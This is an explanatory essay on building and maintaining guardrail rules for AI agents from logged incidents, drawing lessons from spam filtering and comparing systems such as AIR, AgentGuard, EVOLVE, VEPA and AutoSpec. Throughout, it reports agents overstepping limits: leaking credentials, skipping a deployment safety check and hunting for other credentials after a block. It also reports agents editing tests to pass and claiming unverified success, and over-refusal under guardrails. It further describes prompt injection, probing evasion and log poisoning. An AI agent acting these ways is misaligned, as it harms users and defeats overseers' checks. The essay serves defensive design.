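# Building guardrail rules for AI agents from logged incidents when attackers adapt

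## What agent guardrails are and why spam filtering is the comparison

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a shell, a web browser or an email account. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, finds requests in that text such as "run this command", carries them out, and returns the output so that the model can choose its next step. Each request is a tool call, and the logged sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one task is a trajectory. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) represents a trajectory as a list of steps, each with the tool's name, arguments and result. The log may not match what actually happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that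 reports a flight as booked, when what counts is whether the database holds a reservation.

A guardrail is a check outside the agent's own training that blocks, questions or redirects its inputs, plans or actions. Operators add guardrails because trained agents still do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log in which the company's coding agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a live database. In those incidents the agent took more initiative than the user wanted, and nobody had attacked it. Agents can also do damage when an outsider plants instructions in a web page or file that they read, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

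A user might ask a coding agent to share a project's settings with a colleague, and the agent might copy the whole settings directory, including a file with the company's credentials, to a public folder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar near miss at the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and a guardrail stopped it.

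### Where a guardrail can act

There are four places to catch the credentials copy, and each has its own blind spot.

The agent may have made the copy because it followed an instruction in a downloaded file. A check on incoming text looks for such instructions before the agent acts on them. In Claude Code, a probe scans tool results and attaches a warning when something resembles a prompt injection. If the agent made the copy unprompted, this check has no instruction to find.

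Many agents write a plan before they act. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes an incident-response system that checks each new plan against a set of rules before any tool runs. A plan shows intent early, but it may leave out the risk. For example, a plan to "share the settings folder" may not mention the credentials inside it.

A check at the **tool call** can examine the actual command. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) intercepts every proposed call and returns one of three verdicts: pass, block, or feedback that the agent can use to correct the call and retry. A call can also wait for a person's approval. OpenAI's agent toolkit documentation, *Guardrails and human review*, recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, because the toolkit's input checks run only for the first agent in a chain. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026),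 which deals with robots, notes that checks on each low-level action have the richest context but must run fast enough to keep pace with the robot.

An operator can put **instructions in the agent's context**, which is all the text the model has when it chooses a step. One such instruction is "never copy credential files to public folders." TrustAgent, one of the systems that *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) surveys, inserts a fixed constitution at several stages of planning. Instructions like these are easy to add, but they don't enforce themselves and work only to the extent that the agent follows them.

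### Readable rules and guard models

A rule is one readable condition with a response. Xiao and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the credentials case. Their system detects that a sensitive file has already been copied into an unprotected directory. It has the agent delete the copy, then derives a new rule to block the step if the "plan suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders". Anyone can read this rule and object, for example, that it would block some harmless copies of system files and miss a credentials file that was in the project folder all along.

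A guard model is a trained classifier that does the same job without a written rule. Llama Guard, an early example, sorts chat text into fixed categories of harm. When a guard model misses the credentials copy, the operator has no rule to edit and has to gather examples and retrain the model. But a trained classifier can detect patterns nobody thought to write down.

The two overlap in practice because something has to apply the rule. Claude Code's "auto mode", which replaces most requests for the user's approval, has more than twenty block rules written in ordinary prose. A language model applies them by reading the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Accuracy depends heavily on what applies the rules. In *StepShield* (2026), a guard that matched fixed patterns caught 86% of rogue behaviour but also flagged 78% of harmless cases, while a language model acting as judge caught 95.4%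 and flagged 5.6%.

### From incident to rule

A guardrail that grows out of logged incidents goes through a loop:

1. The harness logs the trajectory in which the agent copied the credentials file.
2. A judge, either a person or a model, decides whether it was harmful. The file might have held dummy passwords for a tutorial.
3. A person, or a system that writes rules automatically, turns the incident into a rule: "if the plan copies credential files to a public folder, block it".
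4. The operator tests the new version on a regression set, a store of past attacks and legitimate cases.
5. The operator releases it.
6. Someone who wants the file attacks the rule, perhaps by asking for a compressed archive of the folder under an innocent name.
7. The operator revises the rule, or retires it once it blocks more useful work than it is worth.

Successful attacks at step 6 become new incidents at step 1 if somebody notices them. Anthropic ran a version of this loop with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation. Apollo supplied attacks that had worked, Anthropic strengthened its classifier, and Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of what the old version had missed, but it also missed about 2% of what the old version had caught, and step 4 is there because of losses like these.

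Three problems can spoil the loop.

*Concept drift* is change over time in the data a filter receives or in what counts as harmful. For example, if a company moves its passwords from files to an online vault, the credentials rule no longer matches anything. When attackers cause the change by reacting to the filter in use, it is called *adversarial drift*.

*Evasion by probing* means sending trial inputs to learn what a guardrail lets through, then using whatever passes. An attacker who wants the credentials file might ask for a copy, see the request fail, ask for an archive instead, and keep trying until a request succeeds.

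*Poisoning* means planting inputs in the log so that the guardrail learns a wrong rule. An attacker could stage several fake incidents involving an ordinary backup command, leaving the operator with a rule that blocks backups.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a rule that nobody attacks has a problem with arithmetic. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a rule catches 90% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 0.1%. (A false positive is legitimate work that a guardrail blocks.) The rule catches 90 harmful actions. It also stops 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000. That makes about 1,090 alarms a day, of which about 8% are right. In general:

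share of alarms that are right = (harmful share × catch rate) / (harmful share × catch rate + harmless share × false positive rate)

Better detection barely helps, because even if a rule caught all 100 harmful actions, only 9% of the actions it flagged would be harmful. Cutting the false positive rate by 90% instead would raise that share to about 47%.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about break-ins to computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions that touch ten records each. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, even a detector that missed nothing could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 records. He expected that with many more than that, the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

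Researchers' tests of agents tend to hide this. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. When they recalculated the results of one of their own detectors assuming that 2% of sessions are attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of real overeager actions. At those rates, about 4,000 of some 4,080 daily alarms in the example above would be false. The 17% is also uncertain, because it is based on only 52 incidents, of which about nine were missed.

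False alarms do far less harm when an agent handles them than when a person does. When auto mode blocks a call, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds another route, so a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and included one clearly dangerous command among the approval requests each tester saw. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the decline is what Axelsson would have predicted.

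### What happened to email

Email filtering also began with hand-written rules. The programmer Paul Graham (2002) reports in *A Plan for Spam* that the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. He spent about six months adding more features by hand, but the last few percent of spam was very hard to recognise, and stricter filters blocked more legitimate mail. He then switched to a statistical filter, which learned from past mail how strongly each word indicated spam and combined the fifteen most telling words in a message into one probability. On his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked nothing legitimate. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) dates the first papers on the idea to 1998, but it spread quickly after Graham's 2002 essay, and within months he could count more than 30 statistical filters. Bhowmick and Hazarika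 (2016), in *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*, partly attribute the success of learned filters to easier upkeep, since training a classifier on the mail people receive takes less work than writing and tuning rules. Hand-written rules were still used, and Symantec's rule-based Brightmail remained competitive until the end of the 2000s.

Email is a fair comparison because its attackers see the outcome and try again. When filters blocked the word "free", spammers wrote "f-r-e-e", or split the word with invisible web code so that it still looked normal to the reader. When retrained filters caught one trick, spammers switched to another. Bhowmick and Hazarika also describe active attacks, in which a spammer uses feedback from the filter to discover which innocent words will get a message through. Someone attacking a coding agent gets similar feedback, because they can see whether the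 credentials file turns up in the public folder. Email provides decades of examples of attackers who adapt, while research on agents provides few so far. Only one of the eleven evaluations in Abbasi and colleagues' audit included such attackers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Agent incidents are far rarer than spam. Graham built his filter from about 4,000 spams and 4,000 good messages from his own mail. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code every day, but the company had only 52 real incidents to test on, because each one requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label it. That is too few examples to build a good filter by counting, but a single incident can be enough for a rule. Moving from rules to learned filters worked for email, but it may be the wrong step to copy here.

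Spam filters and agent guardrails also differ in which mistakes do more harm. A spam email that gets through takes a second to delete, and Graham thought that for most users losing a real email was ten times worse, so it made sense to let doubtful messages pass. With agents, letting a bad action through is often worse than blocking a good one. Anthropic grades harm from 0, such as overwriting a scratch file, through 7, for deleting rows from a production database, to 10, for company-wide and irreversible damage such as leaking all of a firm's source code. Leaking the credentials file belongs somewhere in the upper half of that scale. Deleting the public copy, as Xiao and colleagues' system would, does not help if a stranger has already downloaded it, and the company then has to replace every password in the file. When rules are learned from incidents, somebody has to suffer the first one,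 unless it is a test or a near miss.

Rules for agents can also be written in ordinary language, which early spam filters could not use. A pattern that blocks "viagra" misses "v!@gra", and a pattern that blocks one copy command misses a short script that does the same thing. Auto mode's instructions tell the classifier to judge what an action would do, so if the agent writes and runs a script, the classifier checks the script's contents. An agent could persuade a classifier that understands prose to allow a dangerous action, so Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the tool results from the classifier's input. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

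Finally, unlike a blocked spam message, a blocked agent still has a task to finish, and it may work around the rule with no attacker involved. In Anthropic's log, one agent's deployment failed a safety check, so the agent ran it again with a setting that skipped the check. Another agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Auto mode now returns each refusal with an instruction to look for a safer path and not try to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and calls in a person.

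## Writing rules from logged incidents

A logged incident describes a single failure, but a rule written from it must also cover similar failures that have not happened yet, without blocking ordinary work that resembles them. Three recent systems write such rules automatically. AIR writes them as conditions that every later plan must pass, AgentGuard as instructions for the agent to follow, and EVOLVE as small programs.

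### AIR: repair the damage, then write a rule

AIR, the system Xiao and colleagues built, starts from incident rules that people write in advance. Each rule has a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes a harm in plain language, and a remedy. In the credentials case, the trigger is the tool that runs Python code, and the remedy includes a search for other exposed files.

After each tool call, AIR selects the incident rules whose trigger matches the tool the agent used. The agent inspects its surroundings, for example by listing a directory, and decides whether the harm has occurred. If it has, the agent carries out the remedy with its own tools and abandons the task. It then writes a guardrail rule from the record of the incident, which consists of the agent's plan, the tool call, the state it found and the check that matched. The guardrail rule has a trigger, a check and a block,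 and its check applies to every later plan.

So AIR can learn to stop a harm earlier, but it can't learn about a harm that nobody described, because it writes new rules only when an incident rule matches. The written remedies also make repairs more likely to succeed. When Xiao and colleagues removed them and left the agent to work out its own repairs, the share of successful repairs fell from 92% to 81% for a simulated household robot (an "embodied" agent) and from 98% to 77% for a computer-use agent that operates a web browser.

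In a test reported in the paper's appendix, Xiao and colleagues sampled tasks designed to lead agents into harm: 100 for a coding agent, 100 for the robot and 50 for the computer-use agent. They ran the same tasks in three rounds. The agents had no guardrail rules in round 1 and carried what they learned into later rounds.

| Agent | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrail rules at the end |
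|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household robot | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Computer-use | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules stopped all 54 of the coding agent's incidents, so most of the rules must have covered several tasks. The computer-use agent ended with six rules after nine incidents, which is closer to one rule per incident. But rounds 2 and 3 repeated the tasks that had led to the rules, so even a rule that only described its own incident would have seemed to work.

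Xiao and colleagues also tested for false positives. They gave the robot 50 safe tasks that closely resembled dangerous ones, such as microwaving a potato instead of a fork, and gave the computer-use agent 35 ordinary browser tasks. AIR flagged none of them, but this is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. The computer-use agent failed 27 of its 35 tasks because it couldn't cope with the web pages, so it may never have reached the steps where a rule would apply. Zero false alarms in 50 tasks is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, and in the example of a million daily actions, a rate of 0.1% was enough for false alarms to far outnumber real ones. Xiao and colleagues report how many tasks AIR mistook for incidents but not how many safe plans the generated rules blocked, and they did not run this test on the coding agent.

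People wrote the incident rules for those tests. In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote them from a description of the agent and its tools, three example rules and some sample risky tasks, and nobody corrected them. These rules detected 85% of incidents for the coding agent, 96% for the robot and 89% for the computer-use agent, and the resulting guardrail rules prevented about 90% of repeats in each setting. Some of GPT-5's remedies were impossible, such as restoring a file that the agent had permanently deleted. Other rules were too specific or too vague, a problem that affects every system here.

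### AgentGuard: instructions distilled from failed coding runs

In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2027) cover more than harmful behavior. They count a coding agent's run as abnormal if, for example, the agent edits unrelated files, invents the output of a missing command, or claims success without evidence. They worked from a public collection of 642 failures in which reviewers had already marked the action that went wrong, so the judging was done before the rule-writing began.

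Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, and the agent edits the failing test so that it passes. AgentGuard first records a finding: the context, the action, the outcome, the evidence in the log and the stage of work. It then turns the finding into a rule with five fields:

- When: the task calls for a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug.
- DoNot: change the test to get around the failure.
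- Unless: the task explicitly asks for a corrected test.
- Instead: fix the code and run the test again.
- ApplyAt: project changes and validation.

AIR's rules have no equivalent of the "Unless" and "Instead" fields. "Unless" exempts legitimate uses of the same action, and "Instead" gives a blocked agent something to do other than give up or look for a workaround. *SHE* (2026), another system that builds rules from trajectories, also stores an exemption for harmless cases with each rule, along with a priority and the identifiers of the trajectories that support it. An operator who wonders years later why a rule exists can use those identifiers to find and read the incident.

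Dai and Wang drew 461 findings from 282 tasks and merged them into 15 guardrails in five groups, such as "command execution and recovery". The agent loads only the guardrails that concern its current work. They then ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 other tasks, three times with the guardrails and three times without. Each task had several steps, one of which was a trap: an unsafe request, a missing file or command, or an ambiguous instruction.

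| Outcome | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal runs | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Trap handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work done | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Over-refusal | 0% | 19.3% |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Full success means that the agent did nothing abnormal, handled the trap and finished all the legitimate work it safely could. The full-success rate rose even though the agent refused, skipped or abandoned something it could have done safely in 58 guarded runs. This is the best evidence that the rules do more than make the agent more cautious. Reviewers credited the guardrails with preventing misbehaviour in 129 of the 300 guarded runs, and in 100 of those the agent lost no legitimate work. Completion of legitimate work fell from 49% to 42%, a difference small enough to be chance.

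Over-refusal may be worst when real danger is nearby. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) reports that agents' average score on plain tasks with no traps fell by only about 5% when their instructions included a compact set of safety rules. Most of a company's work is presumably of this kind, so the 19.3% figure is probably too pessimistic for everyday use.

There are reasons to discount the gains somewhat. AgentGuard's rules are only text in the agent's context, so nothing enforces them. In 33 of the 100 tasks, Dai and Wang saw abnormal behaviour both with and without the guardrails. Three people reviewed every run and agreed closely, but the rules appeared in the logs, so they could see which runs were guarded. Their expectations could have influenced judgments such as whether an agent "unnecessarily" abandoned a step. I doubt this explains all of the 42-point fall in abnormal runs, but it could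 explain some of it. All the runs also used one model and one software project.

### EVOLVE: checks written as programs

A rule in plain language needs a model to apply it, and the model may read it differently on different days. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, avoid some of this by having models write checks in Python. Their system, EVOLVE, works on each request as follows:

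1. A model names the risk and decides whether the case needs a check. If so, it writes a function that takes the request and the planned action as text and returns "true" when it finds a risk.
2. A second model searches the library for a similar check in the same risk category and, if it finds one, fuses the two.
3. The system runs the check in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage.
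4. An auditing model inspects the code for ten common security flaws, such as letting an attacker inject commands or writing secrets to a log. It can repair a faulty check up to three times. After that, the system discards it.
5. A model weighs the check's result with the other evidence and gives the final verdict.

The audit was necessary because DeepSeek and GPT-4o wrote vulnerable checks despite explicit instructions to avoid these flaws. On average, more than 20% of their checks were vulnerable, and the share reached 50% for GPT-4o's checks on smart-home and other connected devices. Auditing cut the vulnerable share from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek's programming checks, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o's finance checks.

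Those figures came from a model that may have been evaluating its own repairs, so Yang and colleagues asked four outside security researchers to inspect 120 checks from before auditing and 120 from after on each of three benchmarks. The researchers found 25 to 32 vulnerable checks per sample before auditing and 7 to 10 after. The problem and the improvement are therefore both real, but 6% to 8% of the audited checks still had a flaw that an attacker might exploit.

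A check can also be a bad rule even when its code is secure. One of the privacy checks that Yang and colleagues print flags any action whose text contains "copy", "move" or "transfer" together with a phrase such as "public folder". It would flag the harmless "copy the logo to the public folder" but miss `cp -r settings public`, the command that leaks the credentials, because that command contains neither "copy" nor "public folder". The auditing model's instructions cover a check's logic as well as its security, but EVOLVE runs each new check only on the current case. A regression set with both commands would have exposed both mistakes.

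The library seems to help. Yang and colleagues froze it and had GPT-4o judge 252 cases with and without it. Accuracy was 62.7% without the library and 78.2% with it, almost entirely because GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms; it caught about 98% of the unsafe cases either way. However, the library had been built from these same 252 cases, so the test has the same weakness as AIR's three rounds.

The evidence is mixed on whether code raises fewer false alarms than a model. In *StepShield*, the model judge was far better than fixed patterns. In *AgentTrust* (2026), fixed rules wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless actions, and adding a model as a second opinion raised this to 9.0%, though the combination missed fewer dangerous actions. The model blocked more because it lacked information about the project's policies. In a pilot, using the model only when the fixed rules were inconclusive kept about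 80% of the improvement in catching dangerous actions, with about 30% of the extra false alarms. That seems sensible, provided that the fixed rules can reliably identify the cases they can't decide.

### Merging rules and settling conflicts

A system that writes a rule for each incident as it arrives soon has duplicates and contradictions, as well as a long list to maintain. EVOLVE slows this growth through fusion, but its library still grew from 21 checks to 84 over one set of cases.

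AgentGuard merges rules much more aggressively, repeating three operations until nothing changes. If two rules forbid the same action at the same stage and prescribe the same response, it combines them and pools their evidence. If a general rule already covers a specific one, it drops the specific rule, but only when the general rule restricts no additional legitimate work and keeps the specific rule's exceptions. For example, a rule about sending secrets outside the company could replace one about credentials in public folders. If two rules prescribe different responses to what looks like the same action, such as "back up the settings before editing them" and "never copy the settings", AgentGuard keeps them apart or narrows their conditions.

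With rules in prose, someone has to notice the contradiction. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, make it something that a program can find. Their system describes every action with a fixed set of fields, such as the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the recipient, and each field takes its value from a fixed list. A rule is a condition on those fields plus a decision to allow or refuse. Write *d(r)* for the decision of rule *r*, and *Scope(r)* for the set of all actions that meet its condition. Two rules *r* and *s* conflict when

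d(r) ≠ d(s) and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(s) ≠ ∅

In words, the rules give opposite decisions, and at least one possible action falls under both. Suppose one rule refuses to send confidential data to outsiders, and another allows all backups. A backup of confidential data to an outside company falls under both. VEPA's checker finds this case, rejects the new version of the rules and returns the case to the model that proposed that version. The model can then add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. For example, it could split the backup rule into one for internal storage and one for external storage.

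A new version can be free of conflicts and still get a case wrong that the old version decided correctly, which Nguyen and colleagues call a regression. VEPA scores each candidate version on how many new failures it repairs and how much correct behaviour it preserves, then picks the version whose lower score is highest. In their tests, VEPA's updates broke 3.8% of previously correct decisions, compared with 7.5% and 8.5% for two systems that keep their rules in prose. The conflict checker and its companion, which rejects malformed rules, mattered most. Without them, the final F1 score (a 0 to 1 measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) fell by 0.13.

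VEPA also makes a rule wait for evidence before it can block anything. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the rule is wrong. VEPA starts by treating every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* cases that support the rule and *c* that contradict it, the probabilities for *q* follow a Beta(1 + c, 1 + s) distribution, and the rule goes live once the median of that distribution is at most 5%. With no contradictions,

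median = 1 − 0.5^(1/(s + 1))

This first drops below 0.05 at *s* = 13. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32 supporting cases, and two raise it to about 51.

Thirteen cases are too few to be confident in a rule. When the median is 5%, the true error rate is as likely to be above 5% as below it, and the cases that suggested the rule also count in its favour. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge both points. Yet thirteen is also too many to require for rare, serious incidents. If Anthropic divided its 52 real incidents among rules that did not overlap, at most four rules could go live, and no company would want to wait for thirteen credential leaks before blocking them. VEPA allows different thresholds for "allow" and "refuse" rules, so an operator could let refusals start on less evidence. A company could also stage variants of an incident in a test environment to build up the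 count.

VEPA's fixed fields also have drawbacks. A model still has to translate each action into them and can make mistakes, and VEPA cannot express a distinction that its fields don't record. For example, if no field records who can read a folder, nobody can write a good credentials rule in VEPA.

### How general a rule should be

When GPT-5 wrote incident rules for the household robot, one of its checks was about putting a metal fork in the microwave, which misses a spoon. Another was roughly "the microwave may cause a fire", which identifies no particular action and could flag harmless cooking. Xiao and colleagues give the first as an example of a rule that is too specific and the second as one that is too abstract. A better check would be "the microwave is about to run with metal inside", because it describes how the fire starts rather than just naming an object or an appliance. It covers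 the spoon without flagging ordinary food. It doesn't cover an egg that explodes, but that is a different danger and probably needs its own rule. Similarly, in Xiao and colleagues' tests, one rule could cover a cluster of similar tasks, but a new kind of risk usually needed another rule.

The same choice arises with the credentials. Here are three rules that someone might write after the agent copied the settings folder to a public one:

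| Rule | What it catches | What it misses | What it blocks by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: "If a command copies `settings` to `public`, block it." | An exact repeat | The same folder as an archive or an upload; any other project's folder | The same copy after somebody has removed the credentials |
| Too broad: "If a plan moves configuration files out of the project, block it." | Copies, archives and uploads of the settings folder, if the plan mentions them | Passwords in a file of another type, such as a notebook | Backups, deployments, and the user's original request to share harmless settings |
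| Workable: "If a tool call would put working passwords or keys where outsiders can read them, block it. Share the other files and tell the user what is missing." | Copies, archives and uploads from any project, under any file name | Secrets in an encrypted archive; a private folder that becomes public later | Dummy passwords that look real |

A workable rule against exposing credentials has to apply to the tool call, because the agent's plan may not mention them. The checker has to open the folder or archive, recognise a password, and find out who can read the destination. Pattern matching on the command can't do any of this. Rules that are too narrow or too broad are easier to check, which is one reason people end up with them.

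All three rules fit the original incident equally well, so choosing between them requires other cases, such as an archive that the narrow rule misses or a backup that the broad one blocks. An incident log supplies cases like the archive but none like the backup, so a system that learns only from incidents has no way to correct rules that are too broad. It also needs examples of legitimate work, preferably work that looks suspicious.

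In *AutoSpec*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use both sorts of case and also measure how badly experts judge how broad a rule should be. They tested existing expert-written rules on agents' logged runs. The rules for a coding agent were too broad, missing one unsafe run but wrongly flagging 31 safe ones. The rules for a household robot were too narrow, raising no false alarms but missing 35 of 52 unsafe runs. So even experts err in either direction, depending on the setting.

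AutoSpec repairs a rule according to the type of mistake. A false alarm means that the rule is too broad, so it adds a condition or an exception. A miss means that the rule is too narrow, so it drops a condition or adds a new branch. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that flags every network call. It wrongly flags nine scripts that fetch software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The revised rule still misses a script that steals credentials, because the script reaches the network by an indirect route. AutoSpec therefore adds a branch for any run that reads credentials and contacts an outside host. The final rule is:

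(network call AND NOT package manager) OR (reads credentials AND contacts outside host)

AutoSpec finds these conditions with inductive logic programming, which searches for the simplest logical formula that fits a set of examples. Here, that formula is the smallest combination of known conditions that is true of the missed cases and false of the wrongly flagged ones. AutoSpec then tests each candidate rule on all the labelled runs and keeps the best. Keeping formulas small matters because a long enough list of conditions could fit any handful of incidents without catching any others.

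On tasks that Ma and colleagues held back from the rule-writing, the repaired coding rules caught 92% of unsafe runs with no false alarms. The robot rules caught 89%, and a fifth of their alarms were false. These are good results for small sets of examples, but the coding result probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. A model wrote the safe coding examples, with instructions to avoid triggering the security conditions from which AutoSpec builds its rules, whereas safe runs in real work will sometimes trigger them.

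An operator with only one incident to go on still has to choose between a rule that may be too broad and one that may be too narrow. For a harm like leaked credentials, where a miss does far more damage than a mistaken block, there is a good case for starting a little too broad and adding exceptions as false alarms come in. The case weakens if the agent responds to a block by abandoning the rest of its job, as AgentGuard's sometimes did. It fails if nobody has time to review the false alarms, because then no exceptions are added and the operator eventually switches the rule off.

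### New tools and attackers

Even the tests on new tasks used cases similar to those behind the rules. Dai and Wang's 100 evaluation tasks came from the same collection as the failures behind their rules and had the same style of trap. Ma and colleagues split one set of runs at random. A company that adds a tool or changes its model will face situations that differ much more from those in its log.

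*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) suggests how rules could fail when an agent's tools or model change. It reports tests of hand-written rules in AgentSpec, the rule language that AutoSpec also uses, across four sets of tools. Rules written for one set caught almost nothing in the others. For example, a rule about sending a message in the chat program Slack did not cover the email tool, although an attacker could leak the same data through either. A list of permitted actions based on one model's normal behaviour blocked 50% to 90% of harmless Slack runs when the agent ran on Llama or Mistral models. A prose rule about the effect of an action, such as sending secrets to outsiders, ought to work better with new tools than a rule that names a tool. But Xiao and colleagues tested AIR's rules only with the model and tools that had produced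 the incidents, so their results can't confirm this.

Nobody in these tests studied the rules and tried to get past them, either. The risky tasks that Xiao and colleagues used, and the traps in Dai and Wang's tests, existed before the rules. Yang and colleagues came closest to testing an attack. They took 50 risky cases and disguised the requests in four standard ways, including translation, persuasion and known jailbreak wordings that get models to ignore their safety training. EVOLVE classified 92% to 100% of the cases correctly under the three disguises for which they give figures. But all 50 cases were risky, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Nobody changed the disguises after seeing what EVOLVE blocked, whereas an attacker who had read its privacy check would know to write `cp` instead of "copy".

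## How rules go stale and how that is noticed

A rule can stop working even if nobody attacks or edits it. Suppose an operator blocks any command that copies `settings` to `public`, and a month later the team renames `settings` to `config`. The rule is unchanged, but it no longer protects the folder, and the operator gets no alert.

### What changes when a rule goes stale

Let *x* be an action as the guardrail receives it, such as a tool call with its arguments. Let *y* be 1 if the action is harmful and 0 if it is not. At time *t*, a probability distribution Pₜ(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination, and concept drift is a change in that distribution:

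Pₜ(x, y) ≠ Pₜ₊₁(x, y)

The distribution is the product of two factors:

Pₜ(x, y) = Pₜ(x) × Pₜ(y | x)

Pₜ(x) is how often each action occurs. Pₜ(y | x) is the probability that an action is harmful or harmless, given the information the guardrail receives about it.

Often only the inputs change. Leaking credentials is as harmful as ever, but it takes a form that the rule does not cover, as with the renamed folder. A new tool can have the same effect. If the company connects its agents to a cloud drive, an agent can publish the credentials by creating a share link, without copying anything. A new model version can also have this effect if the old model typed `cp -r settings public` and the new one tends to write a short script instead.

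What counts as harmful can change while the inputs stay the same. For example, if the company opens an internal folder to outside contractors, a previously harmless command that copies passwords into that folder now leaks them.

A rule can start blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones at the same time. Suppose a rule stops an agent from copying a settings file because the file contains passwords. If the company moves the passwords to an online vault, the file holds only references to the vault. Copying it is then harmless, but the rule still blocks it. The dangerous action is now a call that prints a password from the vault, which the rule doesn't cover.

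Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, notes that some researchers call a change in P(y | x) "real" drift and a change in the inputs "virtual" drift, but sees little practical need for the distinction. For somebody who maintains rules, it does matter. Write *r(x)* for the rule's verdict on an action. The rule's error rate is

errorₜ = Σₓ Pₜ(x) × Pₜ(y ≠ r(x) | x)

When only the inputs change, the rule fails more often because actions it always misjudged have become common. A tester could have found the gap in advance by trying a script or a share link. When the meaning of "harmful" changes, the rule misjudges actions it used to get right. The regression set also becomes wrong, because its labels record the old meaning.

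Žliobaitė also lists a change in how common each class is. In the earlier example of a million daily actions, 100 of them harmful, about 8% of the rule's alarms were correct. If a better-behaved model attempts only 10 harmful actions a day, the same rule catches 9 of them and still raises about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct, although its catch rate and false positive rate have not changed.

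Much of this happens outside the operator's own code. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that a product's behaviour can change with no visible edit to the program around the model, because model providers release new versions and teams update prompts and documents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable procedures called agent skills, describes skills that fail because an interface or data format has changed, and finds that current systems mostly lack a way to detect this.

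Drift also varies in speed. A new tool can arrive overnight, while a move to a vault may take a year, with some teams on the old layout and some on the new. Other changes recur, such as an audit that requires agents to export configuration files every spring. Žliobaitė warns that the first cases of gradual drift are easy to mistake for random noise. A team that sensibly refuses to change a rule because of one odd report can therefore miss the start of gradual drift.

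### A rule that expired on New Year's Day

The open-source spam filter SpamAssassin adds up points from many small rules and by default marks a message as spam at 5.0 points. One of its rules penalised messages with a date far in the future. *Y2K10 spamassassin bug, 2010 year mails discared as spam* (Romero, 2010) shows the pattern the rule used, `20[1-9][0-9]`. This matches every year from 2010 to 2099, so ordinary mail began to match on 1 January 2010.

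O'Shea (2010) warned in *NOTICE*, the project's announcement that day, that the rule would add up to 3.6 points to all email, and told administrators to update or disable it. The SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason wrote in *SAY2K10 Doh* (2010) that the rule typically added about 3.5 points, so a message needed only 1.5 more to count as spam. The false positive rate was 2% for the first 13 hours of the year.

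A user named Lee Maguire had noticed the mistake more than a year earlier, after reading the rule and seeing what would happen in 2010. Mason corrected the development version but forgot to copy the correction to the stable version that most people ran, and nobody else spotted the omission. The rule was also unnecessary, since a better-written one already covered dates in the future. An automatic tuning program had given the rule its high score, and Mason wanted a person to vet simple rules before the program could score them that high.

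A regression set of old mail would not have caught this, because every legitimate message in it predates 2010. Somebody would have had to give the test messages future dates. Maguire found the fault by reading the rule. Nobody could have found it that way in a trained classifier. But reading a rule helps only if somebody acts on what the reader finds, and the correction that Romero passed on, `20[2-9][0-9]`, postponed the same failure to 2020.

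### How fast filters decay

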